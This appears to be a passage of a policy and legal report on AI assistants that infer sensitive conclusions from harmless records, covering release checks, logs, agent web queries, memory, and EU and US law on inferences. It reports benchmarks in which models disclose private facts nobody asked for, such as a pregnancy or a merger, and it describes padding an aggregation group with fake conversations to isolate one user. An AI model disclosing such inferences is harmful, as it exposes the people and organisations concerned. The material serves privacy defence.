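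These tools assess a text mainly by its own contents, so they are useful when the assistant states a derived conclusion outright. A checker can recognise "the squadron will deploy" as a military plan without knowing which records led to it. The tools are much less useful when four harmless paragraphs together imply the same thing, unless someone has configured the software to look for that combination.

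The Air Force's ACME is more ambitious. In August, the Air Force asked companies for AI that could manage classified information from the first classification decision through declassification, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. In its notice, it blamed the current manual process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and cited a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Pentagon ordered a trial in October, and Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the rollout in late November. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with documents that people mark too high or too low, but could also make mistakes faster.

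### A procedure for releasing an answer

Neither federal guidance nor the available tools give an organisation a complete method. A workable one could have five steps:

1. The software lists every source the assistant read for the answer and finds out which ones contributed. The strictest label among the contributing sources becomes the minimum.
2. A separate checking model looks for a single source that supports each sentence. A sentence without one is a derived conclusion or a mistake.
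3. The checker asks whether the task needs each derived conclusion. If it doesn't, the assistant rewrites the answer without it.
4. If the task does need the conclusion, the software establishes who will receive the answer, including people who may later open the folder where it is saved.
5. The organisation releases the answer, makes it more general, restricts it or refers it to someone with the authority to decide.

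The source list in step 1 needs as much protection as the answer. A list that puts a law firm's invoice beside a freeze on share trading reveals much about the merger, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

Step 2 can miss conclusions that the answer implies but doesn't state. In the hotel example, the assistant asked for a medical refrigerator and a low-sugar breakfast, and each request had a good source. So the checker should also read the finished answer as the recipient would, without the sources, and list what it can infer.

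Step 3 should remove most of the danger with the fewest drawbacks. No task in TOP-Bench required the sensitive conclusion, yet the models usually disclosed it. The employee in the merger example asked only why the large rooms were full, and "another team has booked them for visitors" is a complete answer. Removing the conclusion also makes it unnecessary to judge how sensitive it is. But the software can't apply this step when a user asks for the conclusion itself, such as when a commander asks an assistant to assess what the base's unclassified records reveal.

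Steps 4 and 5 matter for that commander. The assistant can give the commander the answer on a classified system, marked Secret if a guide covers it. It might give the base's supply office a more general version, as advice to stop publishing vaccine orders. If no guide covers the conclusion, the commander has to protect it and refer it to an original classification authority. A company has no such official, but it can refer a doubtful answer to a lawyer or the manager of the deal.

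The form of a restricted answer can reveal sensitive information. If the assistant normally explains why rooms are full but refuses to discuss next week, the employee learns that something unusual is happening. The assistant should give a general answer that it would also give about an ordinary booking. A visible label such as "deal team only" on an answer about meeting rooms is equally revealing. The executive order allows for this problem by letting officials leave details out of a marking if those details would reveal additional classified information.

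### Over-marking, delay and tired reviewers

Sending every doubtful answer to a person would fail because real problems are rare. Suppose five of an assistant's 50,000 daily answers contain a conclusion that needs restricting. A checker that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 500 false alarms a day and four or five correct ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than five people working full time, and after a week of false alarms many reviewers would start approving answers without reading them carefully.

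A stricter threshold would reduce the reviewers' workload but miss more leaks. If the checker flagged only 0.1% of the harmless answers and caught 60% of the sensitive ones, reviewers would get about 50 false alarms and three real cases a day, and two sensitive answers would be released. Automatically removing unneeded conclusions is a better way to cut the workload, because a false alarm then only makes an answer slightly vaguer. The company can also mix planted cases into the reviewers' queue to measure how many they catch.

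A release decision that takes 30 days is useless to someone planning a convoy for tomorrow. In urgent cases, staff can reduce the harm from delay by sending a general version immediately and the restricted one later, but sometimes the recipient needs exactly the sensitive detail that the general version leaves out. Wallin similarly points out that over-classification can keep information from allies who need it to coordinate an operation.

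Over-marking is hard to undo. Someone with access to a document can challenge its marking if they think it is wrongly classified, but under the rules in eCFR the agency has 60 days to give a first written response. Few people would file a challenge over one AI summary. The order provides for sanctions against staff who knowingly or negligently classify information in violation of its rules, but someone checking an AI's proposed label may still worry more about a leak than about an unnecessary Secret marking.

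Organisations can limit over-marking by requiring a reason and an end date for every label stricter than the inherited minimum. A reviewer who restricts the merger answer can write "would move the share price; ends on announcement" in a few seconds. A reviewer who can't think of a reason should release the answer without the stricter label. The software can also reserve human review for answers that will be shared with anyone other than the person who asked, since a private reply about meeting rooms is usually less risky than a summary sent to a mailing list.

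## What should be logged and remembered, and who may read it?

An organisation that checks each answer before release needs a list of the sources behind it, but most assistants store much more in their logs, the records they keep of their own work. Developers read logs to find faults, security staff to trace leaks, and auditors to check that the company followed its rules. In the merger example, the employee receives one sentence, but the log can contain everything used to produce it. The log's readers may include the software supplier's engineers, who could never have opened the company's files.

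| Part of the record | In the merger example | What a reader of the log learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question about full meeting rooms | Who asked, and when |
| Tool calls | Searches for guests, then flights, then invoices | Which kinds of record belong together |
| Retrieved sources | The text of the four records | All the evidence, already picked out from thousands of records |
| Reasoning trace | A remark that lawyers and a trading freeze suggest a deal | The conclusion and the argument for it |
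| Output | The sentence announcing the merger | The conclusion |
| Stored memory | A note that the user asked about the merger | The conclusion, in some later conversation |

Deleting only part of this record is not enough. If the company deletes the answer but keeps the retrieved sources, a reader can still see the four records side by side and infer that a merger is 88% likely. The conclusion also remains if the company deletes the sources and the answer but keeps the trace. In 11.0% of the TOP-Bench cases with reasoning turned on, the conclusion appeared only in the trace.

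The log also collects these conclusions from everyone who uses the assistant. At the earlier estimate of 44 disclosures a day from 50,000 requests, a 30-day log would contain about 1,300 sensitive conclusions, and a six-month log about 8,000. An intruder might prefer that log to the company's files, because the assistant has already searched them.

### Web searches leave a log outside the company

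When an agent searches the web, the search provider receives the query and can store it. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung and colleagues measured how much private information an outsider could infer from these queries alone.

The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions. Some answers are in a fictional company's private documents and others are on public web pages, and most chains require both. The agent needs details from earlier answers to answer later questions. In one example, the agent has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a food retailer called Lee's Market. The answer, 15%, is private. The agent searches the web for it twice, then includes "15%" in a third search on a different subject. Someone who saw all three queries could guess that 15% was the figure the agent was looking for.

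The observer in the experiment is another language model, which receives the web queries in order and nothing else. The researchers measured three kinds of leakage:

- **Intent leakage:** the observer works out what the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the observer can answer a question about the company's private documents when someone asks it.
- **Full-information leakage:** the observer states a true private fact without being given a question.

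The main leakage rate counts a task if the observer gets any private answer or fact at least partly right. It leaves out intent leakage.

| Version of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Chains answered entirely correctly | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for task success | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for task success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only to succeed at its tasks made leakage worse, partly because the model learned to search more. Its web queries rose from 3.8 to 7.4 per task, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from. A company that tunes its own research agent only on results could cause the same change without noticing.

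The privacy training penalised the agent for queries that could leak information. A small classifier estimated how likely each batch of queries was to leak something, both alone and together with the agent's recent queries. The penalty was the larger of the batch's own estimated leakage and the amount it added to that of the earlier queries. Leakage was 15.1% when the researchers penalised only what a batch revealed by itself, and 14.5% when they penalised only what emerged from combining batches. It was 6.5% when they used both, so checking for dangerous combinations does not replace checking each item.

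The privacy-trained model still searched more than the original, at 5.1 queries per task, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% for the original, and included a percentage in 5.3%, compared with 17.3%. Adding a warning about leakage to the original model's instructions reduced its leakage rate only to 25.5%, mostly because the model then searched less. A filter that removed every name from the privacy-trained model's queries cut leakage to 1.1%, but also lowered accuracy to 52.6%.

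Gurung and colleagues describe their setup as a stress test. The observer sees every query from a single task, whereas a real search provider might see many employees' queries mixed together. The researchers also selected questions that encouraged the agent to put private details into its searches. The documents came from only three fictional companies, and the largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters.

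Measured leakage also depends on which model observes and judges. The same model wrote the private questions, labelled the training data and judged the results. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, measured leakage from the privacy-trained model rose from 7.3% to 14.3%. The three versions ranked in the same order, but the 6.5% figure probably understates what a capable observer could learn.

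Even after privacy training, the observer worked out the agent's research questions in 24.2% of tasks. For a company planning a merger, the subject of the research may itself be the secret. A series of searches about one competitor's debts, factories and pension obligations would suggest a takeover even if no query contained a private fact. The company can reduce this risk by searching its own copy of public material, or by using a provider that agrees not to store queries.

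### Memory brings old facts into new tasks

Many assistants also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use such notes appropriately. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts, put the facts into the models' memory, and asked the models to write messages to people such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. A fact such as high blood pressure can belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser.

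The researchers counted a violation if a model revealed a fact at least once in a message where it did not belong. For GPT-5, violations rose from 0.1% of facts after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times. The accumulation follows from simple probability. If a fact has a probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, then over *n* messages:

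probability of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in each message has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten messages. An error rate that looks tolerable for one message can therefore be too high for a memory that lasts for years.

Of the eight models, GPT-4o had the fewest violations (14.8%), but it included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% of the needed facts and had violations for 69.1% of facts. Instructions to protect privacy made models share nearly everything or nearly nothing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A model decided which facts were appropriate, although the researchers kept only the clear cases.

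In CIMemories, the memory already contains the sensitive facts. MemJoin tests conclusions that no single conversation supports, and its results suggest that memory software can sometimes make a conclusion easier to reach. Some of this software merges or links notes as it saves them. Yang and colleagues tested one such system and found that, of the 40 cases that leaked from memory, 15 had not leaked when the model read the full original conversations. Some of the 15 may be due to chance, since a model's answers vary.

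Yang and colleagues also tried giving the model only one note at a time. That stopped the complete disclosures with both systems they tested, but task completion fell from 20.1% to 13.2% with one and from 18.1% to 16.0% with the other. Checking notes as the software saves them would reduce task completion less, but it would miss notes that become sensitive only because of later records.

An expiry date on a note limits how many later records it can be combined with. A company can also keep separate memories for separate kinds of work, so that a note from a legal task doesn't appear in a travel booking. A checker that removes the merger from an answer should also remove it from the notes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can make a model share stored details where they don't belong, so the company should repeat its tests whenever it retrains the model.

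### Auditors need what privacy rules would delete

After a leak, an investigator wants to know which records the assistant read, what it concluded and who received the answer. Several defences, such as limits on what information one person may combine, also depend on this history. But data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs, favours deleting it.

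The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, settles part of this conflict for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

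The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but generally not whole prompts and answers. It prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A recruiter could therefore often log which documents the system used, which version of the model ran and who reviewed the result, without keeping a second copy of every CV. An assistant that answers questions about meeting rooms would not normally count as high-risk.

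US agencies have a different test. Under the Federal Records Act, recorded information is a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and it is worth preserving, for example as evidence of a decision. The agency can destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Under the Archives' August 2026 guidance, some uses of AI create no record. A search for a room number may leave nothing worth keeping, but if a commander reroutes a convoy because of an AI summary, the summary is evidence of why the route changed.

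This test can lead agencies to keep the most sensitive conclusions longest, because officials are more likely to act on them. An agency can meet the requirement by moving the summary into a protected records system and, after confirming that the approved schedule covers the working copies, deleting them.

### A court order can override a deletion policy

In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others against OpenAI, the court had to weigh the need for evidence against users' privacy. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had asked it to erase. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the judge thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

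OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers. It did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of September 26. The company still had to preserve data from certain accounts and keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, which dated from April to September.

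The plaintiffs also asked to read conversations, initially 120 million of them. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but later proposed to hand over only the conversations in the sample that matched searches for the plaintiffs' work. The magistrate judge ordered it to produce the full sample, and a district judge upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. The court considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the logs adequate protection for users' privacy.

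Removing names protects a conversation less than it protects a table of figures, because a long conversation about someone's job, town and illness can contain the same kinds of clue that let Lermen and colleagues' agent identify forum users. Restrictions on who may read the logs and what they may do with them therefore matter at least as much as redaction.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

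A company planning its own logs should assume that a court can suspend its deletion schedule. Not storing data avoids this risk but also makes the data impossible to audit. As a compromise, the company could forbid its AI supplier to store anything and keep a small log itself. A court could still order the company to preserve or produce that log, but the company would control what went into it.

### Do rules for records fit a trained model?

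An administrator can find a log entry and delete it, but can't do the same with material a company has used to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on its own data). Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. No particular group of weights corresponds to a document.

Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, lets US intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (November 2024) applies those procedures to AI models. Acquiring a commercial model generally does not count as collecting the data its developer trained it on. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on protected information, or connects the model to it, must follow its own rules for that information, including any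 on searching, keeping and sharing it.

The guidance also covers outputs. Saving or using an output presumptively counts as collection if the output contains information that the agency does not already hold, but generally does not if the output is "solely" information that the agency has already collected.

A derived conclusion fits neither category clearly. Suppose a model reads four lawfully held records about an American and infers that the person has cancer. The agency already had all four records, but none of them contained the diagnosis. A cautious agency would treat the saved conclusion as newly collected, since it goes beyond what the agency held before. The guidance also asks agencies to explore ways of marking information about Americans in outputs so that reviewers can trace it to the model and activity that produced it. Such marking would make these conclusions easier to find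 later.

In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Feldman accepts the guidance on acquiring models but argues that the rules for modifying them make little sense. For example, Defense Department rules let an agency keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If one document in the training data reaches that limit, the agency may have to discard or retrain the model because it cannot reliably remove that document's influence. Under the sharing rules, anyone who used the model might need permission to see all its training data. The search rules would treat every prompt as a search of that data, although the model generates text instead of retrieving files.

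Feldman expects agencies to respond by buying commercial models that they can't inspect, or by leaving protected documents in a separate database that the model searches. Feldman would instead exempt models if their developers can show that the models don't reproduce protected information, and would apply the rules to what users see. The guidance gives agencies some flexibility by applying the rules on searching and retention only "where applicable", but Feldman thinks cautious government lawyers are unlikely to rely on that phrase. The guidance was supposed to be reviewed every six months, but Feldman reports that no revision has been published.

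The argument is strongest on deletion, because a duty to delete is easy to meet for a file but may require retraining an entire model. But models do sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and Feldman cites studies in which they reproduced them, particularly repeated or unusual ones. A prompt can retrieve a memorised passage much as a search would, so a time limit on keeping the passage makes sense. Feldman replies that noise during training, filters on outputs and adversarial testing can make this risk small.

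Those safeguards mostly address text that a model repeats, but a model can also reveal something that no training document contains. Claude Fable 5.2 did this when it identified who wrote unsigned peer reviews. A model fine-tuned on a company's files might pass a test for memorisation because it never reproduces an invoice, yet still answer correctly that a merger is likely. An exemption like Feldman's should therefore also require tests that use planted facts to check whether the model reveals conclusions derived from them.

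Access rules are easier to apply to a model than deletion rules are. An agency can limit who may use or copy a fine-tuned model without locating any document inside it. An output filter can't adequately replace these limits, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A searchable database is safer than fine-tuning for material that an organisation may later have to delete. Removing a document from the database stops the assistant from retrieving it, but the organisation has to delete copies in logs and memory separately.

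### Designing a log that reveals less

A log entry should take the label of the most sensitive conclusion it contains or supports, because label inheritance fails for logs as it does for answers. A single label for the whole log would be simpler, but it would lock out the engineers who need the log to fix faults, since a large log will almost always contain something highly restricted. Labelling each entry avoids this but depends on a checker to recognise the conclusions. If the checker misses 10% of the 44 disclosures a day, a six-month log will contain about 800 conclusions with labels that are too low.

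Logging references to documents instead of their content reduces the damage from those mistakes. The main log would record that the assistant opened documents 4127, 9034, 2265 and 7718, and the documents would stay in their original systems under their original permissions. An auditor with access to all four could reconstruct the task, while an intruder with only the log would see just four numbers, provided the numbers don't reveal the type of document. Somebody may later edit or delete a document, so for important decisions the company can keep a sealed copy of the version the assistant read.

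In the merger example, separate references would not protect the secret from employees, who can open all four records. The company also has to restrict who may see that one task used them together. Access can have several levels:

| Reader | What they can open | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Times, error messages and model versions | Routine access |
| Security analyst | Document numbers and recipients for one task | A recorded reason |
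| Investigator | The prompt, sources and answer for one task | Approval from a second person |
| Anyone searching across users | Only the fields and dates the search needs | Approval and a record of every search |

The last row needs the most care, because a search across users can reveal a conclusion that appears in no single entry. For example, a security analyst might identify the whole deal team by looking up everyone who had recently asked about one law firm.

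Reasoning traces are good candidates for early deletion. In the 50,000-request example, using TOP-Bench's 11.0%, a six-month log would contain about 1,000 conclusions that appear only in traces, while a one-week log would contain about 40. However, a trace may help explain why an agent behaved badly, so staff should be able to preserve the traces from a suspected incident before the software deletes them.

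If the company only wants to know how people use the assistant, staff may not need to read individual entries. *Clio* (2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum.

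Clio is meant to produce summaries that are less sensitive than their inputs, just as an average salary is less sensitive than the individual salaries behind it. Its developers acknowledge that identifying details could survive if the same mistake occurs at several stages. They also warn that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. For example, if 60 employees of one company ask about redundancy pay, a summary of their questions may reveal planned job cuts without naming anyone.

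A minimum group size is also weak protection against someone who can add conversations. If the minimum is 50, an attacker who knows roughly what one person asked could reach it by submitting 49 similar conversations from different accounts. Anything in the group's summary that the attacker did not write must have come from that person. A company can make this harder by showing the summaries to few people and by not counting new or suspicious accounts towards the minimum.

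## How does personal data law treat conclusions that a system infers?

Personal data law covers many conclusions that a system infers about a person. In the European Union, an inferred fact can get the same protection as one the person disclosed. This protection covers the pregnancy revealed in the expense report, but not the company's planned merger in the other example, because a merger plan is not information about a person.

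The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data. These are data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone.

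An organisation can often process ordinary personal data because it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. That is not enough for special categories of data, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or a duty under employment law. Whether an organisation needs such an exception to process an inferred fact therefore depends on whether that fact belongs to a special category.

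### Three rulings on inferred facts

Lithuania required people in public service and the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. An ethics commission published the declarations online. The commission ruled against the head of one such body, known as OT, for not filing a declaration. OT challenged the decision, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022).

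A reader who saw both partners' names could usually work out their sexual orientation, even though nobody had to declare it. The CJEU therefore held that the partner's name was special category data in this context (law.co.il, *EU Court Takes a Broad View of the Term “Special Categories of Data”*, 2022). *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb, quotes the central passage, which extends the word "reveal" to information that emerges indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". Both names were in one document in this case, but the wording also fits facts scattered across several.

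The CJEU considered only what the published names could reveal, not whether the commission wanted to know anyone's sexual orientation or whether a reader's inference would be correct.

*Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook linking its users' accounts to their visits to other websites and apps, some of which concerned health, politics or dating. The CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. Meta had argued that a visit became sensitive only if the company knowingly used it to put the user in a sensitive category, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site. The formal ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, covers sensitive information about the user or anyone else.

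The third case concerned Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacy needed customers' explicit consent to process their orders. The medicines required no prescription, and a customer might have been buying them for a relative. The CJEU's adviser, the Advocate General, thought the orders were not health data because they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health.

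In October 2024 the CJEU held that the data customers enter when ordering medicines online are health data, even if the medicines are meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability" (quoted in HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*). According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, a link between the product, its use and an identifiable person was enough.

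An employer whose assistant mentions an employee's antenatal appointments therefore can't defend itself by saying that it only asked the assistant to sort receipts, or that the employee was in fact accompanying a friend. This matters because models often infer private information from harmless facts, as the first version of TOP-Bench showed.

### Does this make almost all data sensitive?

The usual objection to these rulings is that nearly any fact about a person could reveal something sensitive. A surname suggests ethnic origin, and a photograph of someone in a wheelchair suggests a disability. In *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data*, Reed Smith gives the example of a donation, which can indicate political or religious beliefs, and considers it unclear where to draw the line.

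Suppose 10% of a company's staff belong to a religion whose members are 1.5 times as likely as other staff to order the vegetarian lunch. An order raises the probability that someone is a member from 10% to only 14%. If members are 30 times as likely to book the prayer room, a booking raises the probability to 77%. The booking is probably special category data and the lunch order probably isn't, but the phrase "a certain degree of probability" does not specify where the line is between 14% and 77%.

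The objection also matters in practice because the exceptions are narrow. A shop can ask its customers for explicit consent, but an employer often can't rely on consent, since staff may not feel free to refuse. If lunch orders were special category data, the employer would need another exception to run a canteen.

One alternative is to look at intention. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator has treated a mere guess about someone as special category data only if the organisation draws the inference deliberately or intends to treat the person differently because of it. That would exempt the canteen and cover an advertiser who targets people by religion. But this test works badly for AI assistants because it would leave out many cases where they disclose something nobody asked about, such as a pregnancy.

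Applying the law only to correct inferences would be worse, because the employer would have to find out whether the employee was pregnant before it knew whether the law applied.

The breadth objection is much stronger against protecting sources than against protecting conclusions. A sentence saying that an employee has antenatal appointments is plainly about health. It is harder to say whether two taxi fares on a card statement were already health data before anyone drew that conclusion. The CJEU's reasoning can cover the fares if the processing allows someone to combine them with the clinic's address. It therefore protects both the whole and the pieces, as if US officials applied classification by compilation and the mosaic theory together. Under this reasoning, better models could make more records sensitive even if the records stay the same.

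### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. A draft leaked shortly beforehand would have largely reversed the three rulings by limiting most special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person.

According to the draft's explanatory text, there was no significant risk where someone could learn a person's health or sexual orientation only through comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. noyb points out that this reverses the wording of the OT judgment. The draft also excluded sensitive information that did not concern a specific person "with certainty", which would have undone the pharmacy ruling. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, visits to a health clinic or a political website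 would have lost their special protection, while a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept it.

The change would have given companies a much clearer rule, and noyb accepts that they find it hard to separate sensitive data from other data. But noyb argues that the rule would have protected the wrong people. Someone who announced that they had cancer would have kept the protection of Article 9, while someone who hid it would have lost that protection when a company worked it out. noyb also says it has hardly ever seen a case in which data revealed a sensitive fact directly. In one case it describes, the Austrian postal service estimated which party people were likely to vote for and sold their addresses for political advertising. The postal service eventually had to pay a €16 million penalty.

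The Commission dropped the change and left the definition of special categories unchanged in its final proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The law firm Skadden listed the CJEU's broad reading among the problems that the proposal failed to address (Skadden, 2025, *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules*).

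The proposal contains a new exception for AI. Developers who collect huge amounts of text will pick up some special category data even if they try to avoid it, and the exception would let them process what remains. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would limit the exception to incidental and residual data that the developer did not plan to process. It would exclude sensitive data that users enter in prompts. A developer who found data covered by the exception would have to erase it. If erasure was impossible or required manifestly disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the system from using the data to infer outputs or disclosing it to others.

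This exception would offer little protection for the assistant in the expense report example. The employer could argue that the clues to the pregnancy were incidental to the task, but the exception requires safeguards against using such data to infer outputs, and the assistant used those clues to infer the pregnancy.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also write into the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

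None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament, with opposing aims. The three rulings stand unless the institutions agree on something else.

### California covers inferences used to build a profile

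The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, treats an inference as personal information if it is drawn from other information about a person and used to create a profile of them that reflects, for example, their preferences, behaviour, attitudes or abilities.

In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, published an opinion concluding that people can ask to see the inferences a business has generated about them, even if they come entirely from public records. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes public information from its definition of personal information, but that exclusion doesn't cover inferences drawn from public information. If a retailer combines public property and marriage records and labels a customer "likely to have children soon", the customer can ask to see the label. The retailer can withhold its formula if the formula is a trade secret, but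 it can't withhold the label just by asserting that the label is a trade secret too.

The opinion is advisory, though courts usually give such opinions weight. It also leaves a gap for AI assistants, because a remark about antenatal appointments in one expense report may not be part of any profile. There is a much stronger case that it is if the assistant saves the remark in its memory and uses it to tailor later answers. EU law does not require an inference to be part of a profile.

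California has since added several rules that affect inferences:

- Since 2023, people have been able to ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information.
- Since 2025, the Act has made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.
- Regulations in force since January 2026 require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer traits such as health or performance from systematic observation of workers, students or applicants. The same applies to inferences from a person's presence in a sensitive location.

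The Act's general right to deletion is weaker because it covers information that a business collected from the person, not what the business itself inferred. The state's rules for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, go further. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests made through a single state website, and those requests cover inferences.

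### A US rule that counts people

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025, treats quantity itself as a danger. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of data about Americans.

| Type of data | Covered if it concerns more than |
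|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other biological "omic" data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The totals cover all transactions between the same two parties over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid the rule by splitting a dataset into small files. The rule still applies if the seller removes names or encrypts the data.

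Exact thresholds solve the problem Quist saw in guidance about "substantially complete" inventories, because nobody has to guess what a number means. But they are arbitrary. Health records on 10,000 people fall below the threshold, and adding one more person puts them above it.

A short conclusion drawn from a bulk dataset usually wouldn't meet the thresholds. Suppose a US company's assistant reads the health records of 50,000 people and writes that a particular executive has Parkinson's disease. The company would break the rule if it sold the records to a Chinese firm, but probably not if it sold only that sentence, because the sentence concerns one person, although it may be all the buyer wanted. A sentence saying that most phones at a military base went quiet last weekend might not count as location data, because it doesn't locate any person or device.

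The rule sets no minimum for precise location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government staff. Where a minimum does apply, small sales can add up to it. A company that sold one buyer 30 new conclusions a day about different people's health would pass 10,000 in less than a year.

The rule also covers access. If a foreign contractor's staff could query the 50,000 records through the assistant, the company would have to consider everything they could obtain, not just the answers they had already received. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot trained on bulk health data can reproduce that data when prompted, and knowingly licensing the chatbot to a covered foreign company counts as evading the rule. A model that revealed only conclusions about a few people, rather than repeating its training data, would be a harder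 case.

### A right to reasonable inferences

These laws all regulate inferences mainly by their subject or number. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed judging whether an organisation should draw an inference at all. They argued that European law protected inferences less well than the data behind them. For example, people could often correct a wrong address but had little power to change a wrong conclusion about their character.

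Their proposal covers high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify because it is a prediction or opinion, and an organisation uses it for important decisions. Before using one, the organisation would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person affected could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

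A lender could infer that an applicant is unreliable from how often they let their phone battery run down. The method might pass a statistical test if such people do miss more payments. The lender would still have to explain why battery habits are an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

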